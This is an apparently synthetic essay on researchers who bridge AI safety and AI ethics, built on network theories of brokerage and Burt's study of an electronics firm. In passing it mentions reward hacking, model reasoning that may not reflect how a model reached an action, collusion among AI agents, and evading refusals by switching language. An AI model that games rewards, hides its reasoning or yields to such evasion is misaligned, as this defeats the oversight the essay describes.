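# Brokers between AI safety and AI ethics: what happens to researchers who work in both fields

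## AI safety, AI ethics and the researchers who work in both

AI safety and AI ethics both study the harm that artificial intelligence can do. AI safety is about systems that fail, escape human control or cause a catastrophe, and much of it deals with the technical properties of models. AI ethics is about bias, injustice, a lack of accountability and other harms from systems that people already use. An outsider might think the two names mean the same thing, as Scott Aaronson, a prominent researcher in quantum computing, did until 2022, when he took leave from his university to work on safety at OpenAI. Soon afterwards he told an audience in Texas that the two communities "despise each other". The mathematician Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and considers the remark exaggerated, but closer to the truth than one would wish.

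Some researchers nevertheless work in both fields. Sociologists call a person who connects two separate groups a broker, and they disagree about whether brokers gain influence or lose standing. Researchers in both AI safety and AI ethics are a good test case because some members of each field think the other's work is misguided.

### What each field studies

AI safety grew out of the worry that a machine far more capable than people could pursue goals of its own and leave humanity dead or powerless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made that case early. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned it into an engineering agenda of five problems, including reward hacking, where a system collects its reward without doing the job. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe how this philosophical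 argument led to the engineering agenda. They also stress the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good and gives high priority to preventing extinction.

A typical safety question today is whether developers can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, since that text may not match the process that led to the act. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that this worry appeared almost only in safety papers, as did self-improving systems and collusion among AI agents.

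AI ethics grew out of older research on technology and society. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) write in *Studying People to Study AI* that it gathered pace once systems in everyday use began to do harm that people could document. A typical question is whether a program that selects patients for extra medical care treats Black and white patients alike. One well-known American program did not. Its developers had used the past cost of a patient's care to estimate how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been looking out for bias.

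A safety researcher would probably call that a badly specified objective, and an ethics researcher would attribute it to an unequal health system, whose inequality the program copied and spread. Both descriptions are correct, but they lead to different remedies. The first suggests giving the model a better target to predict, while the second raises questions about who chose the target, who checked it and what a patient can do about the result.

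The fields also publish in different places. AI ethics has two dedicated conferences, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society), both founded in 2018. AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference. Its researchers publish at general machine-learning conferences, on preprint servers and on laboratories' websites, and hold part of their discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website whose moderators decide who has the expertise to contribute. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, describe the forum as a substitute for a journal. A researcher who wants to be known in both fields therefore has to build two different publication records.

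Coauthorship records show a gap between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Such a gap can exist even where the two groups' opinions overlap, and there are fair objections to sorting people by opinion. *Views on AI Aren't Binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the communities as overlapping and the opposition between them as false. Häggström regards the difference as mostly one of emphasis, and he wants to stop calling ethics "near-term" and safety "long-term", because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

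### The two standing complaints

Roytburg and Miller name the two most common complaints. The "distraction argument", which people in AI ethics make against AI safety, is that talk of unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from harms that are happening now, mostly to people with little power. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called on people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". The complaint is still current. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) refuse to discuss risk from hypothetical future inventions, especially where such talk draws attention away from how risk arises in systems already in use.

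Safety may crowd out ethics if the total attention to the social consequences of AI is fixed, but alarm about safety could also increase that total enough for ethics to gain. Häggström cites two early studies that give some support to the second possibility. Grunewald (2023) tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics after two open letters on extreme risk made news that spring, and found a rise over the rest of the year. Friedrich (2023) found in an experiment that people who had first read about safety concerns gave more support to work on ethics problems. Neither study is conclusive, because other events in AI could explain the rise in 2023, and support expressed in an experiment may not lead to funding.

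Häggström also reports that calls for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics side. He places himself on the safety side, and he relies on his reading and conversations with colleagues rather than on systematic measurement. Even if he is right, the difference may be due to safety's greater resources and visibility. A governance researcher told Bo and colleagues, in a remark about a conference for both fields, that "the safety groups have money and presence", which gives those groups less reason to complain about being crowded out.

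The complaint in the opposite direction, the "scoping argument", is that recommendations from AI ethics are hard to turn into engineering. An engineer who reads that a model should serve justice, or include the people it affects, may agree and still not know what to change in the training data or the objective. This is true of some work in the field but plainly false of the rest. Ethics researchers developed practical methods for auditing systems for bias, as well as model cards and datasheets, which are standard forms for documenting models and datasets. Kroll and colleagues would reject the premise. They consider the search for a technical fix a mistake, since safety takes continual work by organizations and no product can supply it.

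When a researcher works in both fields, colleagues in ethics may think her safety work lends respectability to a distraction, and colleagues in safety may think she has become less rigorous.

### Structural holes and brokers

Suppose that Ruth, Tomas and Wei work in AI safety and that each has written papers with the other two. Ines, Kofi and Lena have done the same in AI ethics. Nobody in the first group has written with anybody in the second. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls this kind of gap, between groups whose members have few ties to each other, a structural hole.

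Now Maya writes one paper with Wei and another with Ines. The safety trio and the ethics trio form nine cross-field pairs, all now connected, but only through Maya. She is a broker, a person whose ties connect groups that are otherwise poorly connected. Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Network Brokerage*, define a broker similarly, as a go-between among actors who have no other connection. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, starts from the premise that opinion and behaviour vary less within a group than between groups. This may give Maya an advantage, because she hears things from Ines that Wei's friends have never had to consider.

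The broker's position is fragile. If Tomas and Kofi write a paper together, Maya keeps all her coauthors, but only one of the nine pairs of safety and ethics researchers, Wei and Ines, still needs her for its shortest route. Two other pairs gain a route that is as short as the one through her, and the remaining six gain a shorter one. A broker who tries to close the gap between the fields is therefore working against her own advantage.

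A bridging researcher, by contrast, is anyone who works on both catastrophic risk and present social harms, whatever her ties. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave an example of such work at the Stanford workshop of November 2023, which Valenzuela and Harding record. He and Simon Zhuang had studied badly specified goals, a safety problem, in the case of a person who cares about many features of the world but can only optimize a measure that covers some of them. They proved that, under mild assumptions, continuing to optimize the measure leads to states that are arbitrarily bad for her, because the process takes value from the features that the measure omits. Hadfield-Menell then applied the same mathematics to many people who each care about one feature. Anyone whose feature the system ignores ends up actively worse off, rather than just missing out on some benefits, so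 the theorem is also an argument for including people whom designers tend to leave out. Audience members objected that the proof assumes the features are independent, and that the conclusion might be avoidable without that assumption.

The argument joins the two fields' concerns, but whether its author is a broker depends on whom he works with and whether those people already work with one another.

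### Sociotechnical safety

Sociotechnical safety is the obvious place to look for brokers. It treats the safety of an AI system as a property of the model together with its users, institutions and setting. The idea comes from engineering aircraft, nuclear plants and other hazardous systems, where accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways, nobody told the pilots, and fatal accidents followed. By the same reasoning, a good score on an alignment or fairness benchmark measures a component and cannot show that the whole system is safe.

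*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from a group at Google DeepMind, turned the idea into a three-layer testing scheme. For misinformation, the first layer is the model's capability, measured by how often it produces false statements. The second is the interaction between people and the system, because whether anybody believes those statements depends on who uses the product and how clearly it labels synthetic content. The third is the effect on society, for instance on trust in the news, which depends partly on whether a country has working institutions for checking facts. A laboratory's safety team could run the first test alone, but the other two call for methods that researchers on the ethics side have more experience with.

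The two fields also share people and meetings. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, argued in *AI safety on whose terms* (2023) that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions about advanced AI. Lazar later co-organized the Stanford workshop, which brought together safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges past conflict between the groups and looks for projects that serve aims they share. The team includes staff of a US government centre for AI standards, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks) and several universities.

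Still, calling work "sociotechnical" is little guarantee that it connects safety and ethics. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) reviews 32 papers that use "alignment" to mean safety constraints, such as refusing harmful requests. The social part of these papers is typically a set of standards for scoring the model's answers, often taken from older datasets without examination. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call sociotechnical safety "a natural candidate for bridging" but leave it out of their comparison because they find it unclear what the term means in practice. Kroll and colleagues take a thoroughly sociotechnical approach but do not want to take part in the debate on existential risk.

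### Topics, coauthors and trust

Working on both AI safety and AI ethics, having coauthors in both fields and being trusted in both are different things, and readers can easily mistake a study that measures one for a study of another.

Work in both fields is easiest to count by topic. Of the authors with at least two papers in Roytburg and Miller's collection, 51% matched keywords from both the safety list and the ethics list. Not all of these authors are brokers, since the fields remain divided and a small set of authors accounts for most of the connections between them. Similarly, in the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of 93 researchers named more than one research area, but those whose main area was technical reported the least collaboration across disciplines.

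Coauthorship is better evidence of contact, but it is narrow. Roytburg and Miller use it as a proxy for active collaboration and say it misses other kinds of exchange, such as the influence that appears in citations. It also doesn't show how close the contact was, since a joint paper can come from a ten-year friendship or a week's help with the statistics.

Trust is harder to observe, because no database records it. Maya has it if both Wei's and Ines's colleagues would ask her to review their work, recommend her for a post or take her word on a matter they cannot check. The conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the two fields together, shows that researchers can meet without building much trust. Researchers who spoke to Bo and colleagues were glad of such meetings but found the opportunities for bridging superficial, and one said that it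 "didn't quite work this year". These remarks come from only a handful of interviews, but a coauthorship network cannot supply this kind of evidence.

### What may happen to a broker

Researchers who connect the two fields may gain influence because they can combine what each side knows. They may instead lose standing on both sides, because each suspects them of belonging to the other. A third possibility is that their standing among their peers stays low but other institutions reward them, such as a laboratory that has to answer to engineers and regulators, a government that is writing rules, or a foundation that wants a broader programme.

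Signs of influence would include appointments, funding, advisory roles and citations from both fields. Signs of marginalization would include rejected papers and proposals, absence from the core venues, public attacks, and exit from one field or from research altogether. Several of these signs are ambiguous. A senior appointment at a laboratory fits both the first answer and the third. Only the regard of peers can distinguish between them, and citations from both fields are a rough measure of that regard. Rejection is common among researchers, so it is evidence of marginalization only if bridging researchers face it more often than colleagues of similar age and record. Absence from core venues is easy to establish for AI ethics, which has two conferences, but much harder for AI safety. Exit is the hardest sign to interpret, because a researcher who leaves a university for a government institute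 may have lost standing among her peers or improved it.

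## Theory: why a go-between might gain influence or lose standing

### The third party

The idea of the broker goes back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel. In *The Sociology of Georg Simmel*, he considers what a third party can do when two others quarrel. The third may mediate, repeating each side's claims to the other without the anger so that each hears the other's argument, and then leaving the decision to them. But the third may also exploit the quarrel. Simmel calls this figure the *tertius gaudens*, the third who enjoys. One of his examples is a small party in a parliament where two big parties are about equally strong. Because its few votes decide the outcome, it can demand a lot in return for them. He thought a third party could benefit even when the two sides were only strangers to each other.

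Simmel also explained why mediating can be uncomfortable. Mediators who are impartial because they are equally distant from both parties have a fairly easy time, which is why medieval Italian cities often brought in judges from outside. The position is much harder for a mediator who is impartial because she is equally close to both. Nobody can inspect the balance of her sympathies, so both parties often doubt it, and a conflict over personalities can harm her more than if she had taken a side. A bridging researcher is nearly always in this second position. She writes for both fields and probably has friends in both, so a colleague who wonders whose side she is on can easily find evidence of her ties to the other field.

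The third party's advantage is also precarious. Simmel points out that it disappears once the other two unite, and that it can disappear even if they do not reconcile. In the English industry of his day, trades such as plumbers and blacksmiths fought over who was entitled to which job, and an employer could threaten to give either trade's work to the other. The proposed remedy was a standard wage for each job, whichever trade did it. The employer would still choose whom to hire but would no longer gain from the quarrel, even if the trades went on disliking each other. Similarly, if AI safety and AI ethics accepted the same procedure for testing a model before its release, they might need fewer go-betweens, even if the two fields remained at odds.

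### Why bridges tend to be weak

Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, applied the triangle to whole networks of acquaintance. He defined the strength of a tie as a combination of the time two people give it, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. He argued that if Maya has strong ties to both Wei and Ines, Wei and Ines will almost always have at least a weak tie. They will run into each other because both spend a lot of time with Maya, and they are more likely to get on because both probably resemble her. If they know of each other, anything short of a friendly relation also puts a strain on everybody. Granovetter calls a triangle with two strong ties and no third tie the "forbidden triad". He cites Davis's analysis of 651 maps of who chose whom in a group. In 90% of them, triangles with two mutual choices and one missing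 link were rarer than chance would produce.

A bridge, meaning a tie that is the only route between two people, is therefore nearly always weak. If Maya's ties to Wei and Ines were both strong, the two of them would soon be connected directly. As a result, news reaches strangers mostly through weak ties. When people tell a rumour only to their close friends, many of those friends hear it two or three times, and it never leaves the circle.

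A weak tie to the other field is enough for a researcher to learn that its members have a better way of doing something, but perhaps not enough to learn how to do it. Burt's *Network Structure of Advantage* (2012) lists several studies in which strong or "wide" bridges did more than weak ones for the transfer of knowledge, the spread of complex ideas or creativity. But by Granovetter's reasoning, a strong bridge is improbable, at least while Maya's friends in the two fields are willing to befriend each other. If they refuse because each distrusts the other's field, they may remain unconnected, with Maya under strain between them.

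### Burt's case for the broker

Burt shifted attention from the strength of a tie to the gap it crosses, which he called a structural hole. "Tie weakness is a correlate, not a cause," he wrote in 1992 (quoted by Kwon and colleagues). He argued that a tie is valuable because it spans a structural hole, whether the tie is weak or strong.

Such holes form because people who talk every day stop explaining themselves. They shorten long arguments to phrases, and the phrases pick up further meanings that nobody writes down. When a safety researcher says "reward hacking", a colleague will think of many examples, while an outsider may know what both words mean and still miss the point. Burt calls such knowledge "sticky" because it moves easily within a group but badly between groups. The people on either side of a hole may be well aware of each other but busier with their own group's affairs. This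 description fits AI safety and AI ethics, whose members know of each other and complain about each other.

Burt's standard illustration compares two imaginary managers, James and Robert, who have seven contacts each. James's contacts all belong to one group and talk among themselves, while Robert's come from three groups and have no contact with one another. According to Burt, Robert sees things earlier, sees a wider variety of them, and has practice translating what one group knows for another. He is better placed than James to bring a group something new, but less well placed to get it to agree.

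It is unclear how far this applies to research. Much of what a manager hears is private, but anyone can read a great deal of AI research online. Maya can't learn of a paper much earlier than Wei if he could download it himself. He probably won't, though, and if he did, he might not see how it relates to his own problem. Translation is therefore likely to be the largest part of her advantage. It also takes the longest to learn, because she has to know both fields well enough to notice when they use the same word to mean different things.

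Burt distinguishes four levels of brokerage. The simplest is to make each side aware of the other's interests and difficulties. He thinks this matters because so much conflict comes from people misunderstanding each other's constraints. Maya could explain to her safety colleagues that ethics researchers who audit a commercial system often have no access to the model itself, so they have to rely on documents, interviews and the product's public behavior. She could tell her ethics colleagues that somebody who studies whether a model's written reasoning is faithful is working on text from a present-day product rather than speculating about future systems.

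A broker can also transfer a practice. Ethics researchers routinely report a system's errors separately for each group of people, since a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. A safety team could borrow this practice by checking whether a model that refuses dangerous requests in English also refuses them in Yoruba or Bengali. Maya would have to present the idea in terms of something the team already worries about, in this case that an attacker could get round a safeguard by changing language.

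Analogy is harder because it connects groups whose work appears to have nothing in common. Burt remarks that people who have spent a long time in one group tend to look for differences that let them say "our situation is different", and that anyone who wants to find differences can. Hadfield-Menell drew this kind of analogy when he moved from one person with many concerns to a society of many people, and his audience's objection to the proof may point to a real limit of the analogy. A broker has to be able to tell objections that identify a real limit from reflexive claims that a group's situation is different.

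The highest level is synthesis, in which the broker combines elements from both groups into a belief or practice that neither had. The three-layer testing scheme by Weidinger and colleagues is a reasonable example.

Synthesis usually produces a paper with named authors, but awareness leaves almost no record because people don't publish the conversations that make a colleague less annoyed. Studies that rely on publications will therefore miss much of this simplest form of brokerage, which may also be the most common.

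### Constraint and betweenness

To measure room for brokerage, Burt calculates its opposite, which he calls constraint. For a person i the formula is

c_i = Σ_j (p_ij + Σ_q p_iq p_qj)²

Here j is each of the person's contacts in turn, and p_ij is the share of her network time and energy that she gives directly to j. The inner sum adds what reaches j through each other contact q, which is the share she gives to q (p_iq) multiplied by the share q gives to j (p_qj). The bracket is the proportion of her network that depends on j, directly or indirectly. Squaring it gives heavy dependence on one contact more weight than light dependence on several, and the outer sum adds the results for all her contacts.

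If a researcher divides her time equally among four coauthors who don't know each other, there are no indirect routes and the inner sum is zero. Each coauthor contributes 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Together, they give her a constraint of 0.25.

If all four coauthors know one another, each also divides his time equally among her and the other three. Each coauthor then receives a quarter of her time directly, plus three indirect shares of a quarter times a quarter, which add up to 0.1875. The bracket is therefore 0.4375 and its square is about 0.19. Adding the squares for all four coauthors gives her a constraint of about 0.77.

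If her four coauthors form two separate pairs, each divides his time equally between her and one partner. The indirect share for each coauthor is a quarter times a half, or 0.125. Adding the direct share of 0.25 gives 0.375, which is about 0.14 when squared. Summing the squares for all four coauthors gives her a constraint of about 0.56.

A larger network lowers the score. With five contacts, the score is 0.20 if none of them know each other and about 0.65 if they all do. Burt multiplies scores by a hundred, so he reports these as 20 and 65. A very small, tight network can score slightly above one, and Burt records such scores as one.

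The formula does not include researchers' fields, so low constraint is an unreliable sign that someone bridges the two. A safety researcher with four safety coauthors who have never met has a constraint of 0.25, even if she has no connection with AI ethics. A colleague who has written with one pair of safety researchers and one pair of ethics researchers does bridge the fields, but her constraint is higher, at 0.56. Team size also distorts the figure. If five people have written one paper together and nothing else, each has four coauthors who all know one another, and each scores 0.77.

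Betweenness is a better guide to who connects distant parts of a network. For every pair of other people, it measures the share of the shortest routes between them that passes through a given person, and her score is the sum of these shares. Someone whose four contacts are connected only through her scores six, one for each pair of contacts. If a second person offers one of those pairs an equally short route, that pair adds only a half to her score.

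Betweenness is different from the number of contacts a person has. When Maya has written only with Wei and Ines, she has two coauthors, the same number as Ruth, who has written only with Tomas and Wei. But Maya has a betweenness of nine because nine cross-field pairs depend on her to connect them, which is 60% of the fifteen pairs among the other six people. Ruth's betweenness is zero because nobody needs her to reach anybody else.

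Even so, high betweenness doesn't prove that a person works across the gap. Wei has never written with an ethics researcher, but Ruth and Tomas can reach Maya, Ines, Kofi and Lena only through him, so he scores eight. Nearly all of that score comes from his link to Maya. Burt similarly warns that betweenness across a large network includes indirect access to structural holes and is better read as a measure of centrality or status.

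### Five roles

A broker's prospects also depend on whether she belongs to the groups she connects. Roger Gould and Roberto Fernandez used this to distinguish five roles, which Kwon and colleagues set out in their review. They call the consultant an "itinerant broker".

| Role | What the broker does | A plausible case |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Connects two members of her own group | A safety researcher introduces a team that studies the inside of models to a team that tests their behaviour |
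| Gatekeeper | Takes in another group's knowledge and passes it to her own | A safety researcher reads the FAccT proceedings and teaches her laboratory colleagues to audit for bias |
| Representative | Takes her own group's knowledge to another | An ethics researcher presents a study of a welfare algorithm at a safety workshop |
| Consultant | Connects two members of a group to which she does not belong | A historian of technology puts two safety researchers in touch who have the same problem |
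| Liaison | Connects members of two groups and belongs to neither | An official at a standards body gets a safety researcher and an ethics researcher to draft a test together |

Coordinators and consultants do useful work but don't link the two fields. A gatekeeper does link them, at little risk, since she only has to convince people who already consider her one of their own. A representative has to persuade strangers, and her own side may wonder what she conceded to them. The liaison is the closest of the five to Simmel's judge from another city. She has no home group, so she can't disappoint one, but no group will defend her either.

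The scheme assigns each person to only one group, so it has no place for Maya if, after years of work in both fields, she is a full member of each.

### Keeping people apart or introducing them

Holding a position between two groups does not determine how a broker uses it. Simmel's "third who enjoys" has an interest in keeping the other two apart, and Simmel describes rulers who stirred up quarrels to do so. A modern broker can keep her contacts apart and stay indispensable by more innocent means. According to Kwon and colleagues, she may learn a technique from one contact and deliver it to another, or coordinate the two so smoothly that they never need to meet.

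David Obstfeld called the opposite behaviour *tertius iungens*, the third who joins. This broker introduces her contacts to each other, or helps people who have already met to work together. If Maya persuades Wei and Ines to write a paper with each other, every route between the two fields can run directly from Wei to Ines. Maya then loses her advantage on both measures. Her betweenness falls from nine to zero, and her constraint rises from 0.50 to about 0.78 because Wei and Ines now give part of their time to each other.

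In practice she may keep some of it. Obstfeld distinguishes a brief introduction, after which the broker matters less and less, from sustained joining, in which the parties continue to need her. Wei and Ines might still want someone to settle what "harm" means in their shared paper. Maya may also earn gratitude, which no network measure records. Kwon and colleagues report an argument by Baker and Obstfeld that keeping people apart works better in competitive settings with few ties, while bringing them together works better in cooperative settings with many. Kwon and colleagues also cite research in which keeping people apart helped brokers get new information and bringing them together helped brokers carry out new ideas.

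AI research has features of both settings. Researchers compete for posts and grants, but their papers are public, so a broker can hardly hide one field from the other and would find it difficult to keep them separate for long. A decline in a broker's betweenness is weak evidence that she has been pushed aside, since successfully introducing people from the two fields to each other would also lower it.

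### How a go-between loses standing

David Krackhardt, who studies networks in organizations, describes a broker who holds the position Burt recommends but has very little freedom to use it. Dekker (2006), in *Measures of Simmelian Tie Strength, Simmelian Brokerage, and, the Simmelianly Brokered*, summarizes the argument. Krackhardt starts from Simmel's view that the great change in social life comes when a group grows from two people to three. In a pair, either person can hold out for what she wants, because the pair ends if she leaves. Three or more people can form norms and hold each member to them. Ties inside such a clique last longer, and its members resolve conflicts more easily, but each of them has less individuality and less bargaining power. Someone who belongs to two cliques faces two sets of expectations, and Kwon and colleagues quote Krackhardt's phrase for such connections,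 "ties that torture". If the expectations conflict, she experiences what psychologists call role stress, and Dekker concludes that the position harms her performance.

Burt's formula doesn't capture this. Suppose Maya now writes with all three safety researchers and all three ethics researchers, while the two trios still have no contact with each other. Her betweenness is still nine, as it was when she knew only Wei and Ines. Her constraint falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.46, because she has more contacts, which makes her slightly freer by Burt's measure. But she is much less free by Krackhardt's, because two close groups now have views about what she should work on.

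Safety colleagues may expect a broker to treat human extinction as the main thing at stake and to post early results on the Alignment Forum, while ethics colleagues may expect her to start from people who are being harmed today. Burt thinks a broker can show different beliefs and identities to contacts who never meet. This would be risky in a field where researchers record their talks and argue on social media.

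But Dekker also describes a case in which becoming a broker of Krackhardt's type helps. Burt had suggested that members of a minority in an organization benefit when a broker from the majority vouches for them and mentors them. If the mentor shares contacts with the newcomer, both become brokers of Krackhardt's type, and the newcomer benefits. By the same logic, a doctoral student who works in both fields might do well under a professor respected in both, and badly without one.

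In *Resources and Relationships* (1997), Joel Podolny and James Baron moved the argument from stress to identity. They pointed out that some of a person's contacts not only give her information but also tell her what they expect of her and what her role is. She gets better information when her contacts don't know each other, but clearer expectations when they do and agree, because she and they then share one consistent idea of her job. A student whose safety supervisor wants a benchmark and whose ethics supervisor wants a year of interviews may hear more interesting ideas than her friends and still leave both projects unfinished, so the same network can improve her ideas and hold back her career. The danger is presumably greatest at the start, when she has no reputation of her own and relies mostly on other people's expectations.

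A researcher can be clear about her own work and still puzzle the people who judge it. Ezra Zuckerman's *The Categorical Imperative* (1999) is about companies and the stock-market analysts who cover them, but its reasoning is general. An audience with too many candidates first sorts them into kinds, then compares those of the same kind. Being different helps a candidate in the comparison, but a candidate who fits no kind never gets that far. Editors, hiring committees and grant panels all work somewhat like this. A safety reviewer may find Maya's paper interesting but doubt that it is really about safety, and an ethics reviewer may have the matching doubt, even if neither dislikes her or her friends in the other field. The damage would probably be quiet, with few citations and polite letters about fit.

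The penalty should shrink if audiences come to recognize work that combines the two fields as its own category. Sociotechnical safety might become such a category, with its own reviewers and job advertisements. Its researchers would be easier to classify, but they might also become specialists in a third field, with no particular need to talk to people in the other two.

Suspicion of divided loyalty, by contrast, requires a conflict. If Wei believes that people in AI ethics want to shut his field down, he will take Maya's friendship with Ines as a sign of where Maya's loyalty lies. Social psychologists have long observed that people like their feelings to be consistent, and it is inconsistent to like someone who likes your enemy. Maya may protest that she is fair to both sides, but Simmel noticed that people disapprove of impartiality too. He traces this disapproval back to Solon in ancient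 Athens and considers it healthy for society, though the charge of cowardice that goes with it is often unjust. Suspicion of divided loyalty should lead to open criticism rather than the silence that Zuckerman's kind of trouble brings, and it should get worse whenever relations between the fields do.

The way reputations form may add to a broker's difficulties. Burt argues that a lasting reputation, good or bad, comes from a closed group whose members discuss the person with each other, and his data on bankers fit this. The people who think well of a broker are often scattered and don't talk to each other, so their opinion may fade, whereas a doubt about her that starts inside a close group is likely to persist there.

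These arguments all concern how brokerage affects people, but people's standing may also affect whether they become brokers. Granovetter mentions a study of public-health programmes by Becker, in which central figures were the first to adopt a new programme if it seemed safe, and marginal figures were the first if it seemed risky. Becker attributed this to central figures having professional reputations to protect. If working across AI safety and AI ethics looks risky, some of the people who try it will have had little standing to lose. If a study found them on the margins of both fields, researchers would need to know their earlier standing to tell whether brokerage had lowered it.

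### Who does the judging

Burt's theory allows for these losses. In *The Network Structure of Social Capital*, he concludes that people gain more from spanning holes than from belonging to a closed group, but that the gain depends on circumstances. One important circumstance, according to his later chapter, is whether people accept the broker. They will ask whether she is competent in the matter, whether she will look after their interests if something goes wrong, and how accepting her proposal will look to their colleagues. High rank helps to reassure them. The question about colleagues is especially awkward for a bridging researcher, because somebody may privately admire her idea and still not want to be the one who introduces it.

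The theory also depends on who judges the ideas. Burt broadly defines a good idea as "one that people praise and value". In his study of an electronics firm, the best-known support for the theory, the judges were senior managers, who presumably wanted the whole supply chain to run better, whichever unit an idea came from. Burt describes the firm as a place that rewarded people for building relations across its holes. It therefore had a common evaluator with power over pay and promotion and a reason to value both sides.

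AI safety and AI ethics have no management in common. Suppose Maya writes four good papers in two years, two for each field. A safety hiring committee that gives no credit for ethics papers counts two, and compares her with a specialist who has four. An ethics committee that gives no credit for safety papers does the same. If jobs go to the best record in each field, she may lose both competitions despite doing as much work as either winner. With the same papers and coauthors, an employer who needs both kinds of work would count four, and may add something for the connections between them. If relations between the fields are bad enough, a committee might even count the other field's papers against her, and her total would then be lower than if she had not written them.

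Her independence also matters. Simmel's essay *Superiority and Subordination as Subject-matter of Sociology II* considers a subordinate with two masters who disagree. Their conflict will often crush him if he depends on them entirely, but if he has some power of his own and some freedom to use it, he can become the third who enjoys. A tenured professor with her own grant can wait for researchers in the two fields to change their minds, or choose between their offers, while a student who needs a reference from each field can't do either.

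So which prediction holds depends on whether somebody who matters to the broker's career values work from both fields. If her peers in each field do, she should gain influence among them, as Burt predicts. If nobody does, the theories of loss apply in full. A laboratory, government or foundation that values both could reward her even if her peers remain unimpressed, but its support may hurt her standing with some of them. Some ethics researchers make a point of studying AI companies critically, and they may see a senior post at one as a sign that she has sided with the companies.

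## Studies of brokers in firms, science and politics

Researchers have studied brokers in companies, in academic science and on Twitter, where the people who judge them differ a good deal.

### One electronics firm

In 2001, Burt studied the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. In an online questionnaire, he asked each of them for one change that would improve the supply chain, whom they discussed such matters with, and how often those people talked to one another. He used the 455 completed questionnaires to calculate the managers' constraint, which is low when a person's contacts have little to do with one another. Nobody had named 193 of the managers as a contact, so he gave them the maximum score of 100. Treating them as a separate group did not change his results.

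The company had many gaps that a broker could bridge. Of the 514 connections among its 89 most senior supply-chain people, only 15 directly linked managers in different business units. The rest were within one unit or involved headquarters. One manager told Burt that he didn't want his people "even thinking about alternatives", because they would spend two weeks on one and then learn that the existing solution was 90% as good.

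The company nevertheless rewarded people who talked across the gaps. Burt compared each manager's salary with what the firm normally paid for the same rank, job, age, education, business unit and location. In the lower ranks, constraint made no clear difference. Among senior managers, a constraint score ten points lower was associated with about $2,200 more in salary, and among directors and vice-presidents with about $6,900 more. Across all ranks, 42% of managers got a promotion or an above-average raise in the following year. Burt estimated the chance at 68% for a manager with a constraint of 10 and 28% for one with a constraint of 100.

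Two senior managers, each in charge of the supply chain in one of the company's largest business units, then rated the 455 ideas from one to five without knowing whose they were.

| Manager's constraint | Average rating of the idea | Share of ideas that both judges dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| 11–45 | 2.4 | 14% |
| 46–71 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 72–100 | 1.5 | 43% |

One highly rated idea was to involve supply-chain managers while the company was still preparing a bid, before engineers had written a familiar but expensive vendor into the bid. A manager with a constraint of 80 answered the question by describing his team's trouble getting budgets posted by part number. One judge declined to rate his answer, explaining that he had skipped ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny".

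Managers with higher rank or more education also had higher-rated ideas on average, but these differences disappeared once Burt took constraint into account. He estimated that managers with half as much constraint scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale. That is a sizeable difference, but constraint and all his other variables together explained only 15% of the variation in ratings, so many well-placed managers must have had poorly rated ideas.

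The shared bosses matter to this result. The two judges ran rival operations, but Burt found no significant tendency for either to favour his own people or mark down the other's. The judges' careers depended on the value of the ideas they sponsored, wherever those came from.

Burt considers another explanation for the ratings, that people at the top simply like ideas about their own main problem, getting the units to work together. He doubts it because rank made no difference to the ratings once he had allowed for constraint, but he calls this a hunch and says only an experiment could settle it. If this explanation is right, his ratings show that brokers please people whose job is to get groups to work together, and few people in AI safety and AI ethics have that job.

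The result is also limited because the judges did not know who had proposed each idea, so their ratings cannot show whether they would have distrusted brokers. Pay and promotion could reflect such distrust, because supervisors knew whom they were rewarding, and brokers did well on both. But these supervisors had no reason to see the other business units as a harmful distraction.

Ten months later, Burt gave the supply chain's new head a list of the 100 top ideas and asked which managers had tried to win support for theirs. The new head named 16. Most managers who had discussed their idea had done so with their closest colleagues, who already talked to one another, but the 16 had discussed theirs more widely. Burt concluded that good ideas came from places where groups met, but then spread in a way that kept the groups apart.

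Kwon and colleagues report something similar among inventors. Fleming, Mingo and Chen found in 2007 that brokers' collaborations led to new patents, but that brokerage hampered the spread of those inventions. The company Burt studied paid its brokers well and remained divided, so even if researchers who bridge AI safety and AI ethics prosper, the gap between the two fields may not be closing.

### How long bridges last

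In *Bridge Decay* (2002), Burt followed the working relationships of a group of bankers for four years. About nine in ten of the bridges he saw in one year had disappeared by the next.

Kwon and colleagues mention other reasons for such losses besides the weakness of most bridges and the strain of conflicting demands. A broker's contacts may suspect that she profits from what they don't know, and if she falls out with one of them, the two have no mutual friends to help them reconcile. If Maya and Ines quarrel over a draft, Ines's colleagues in AI ethics have no particular reason to want Maya back.

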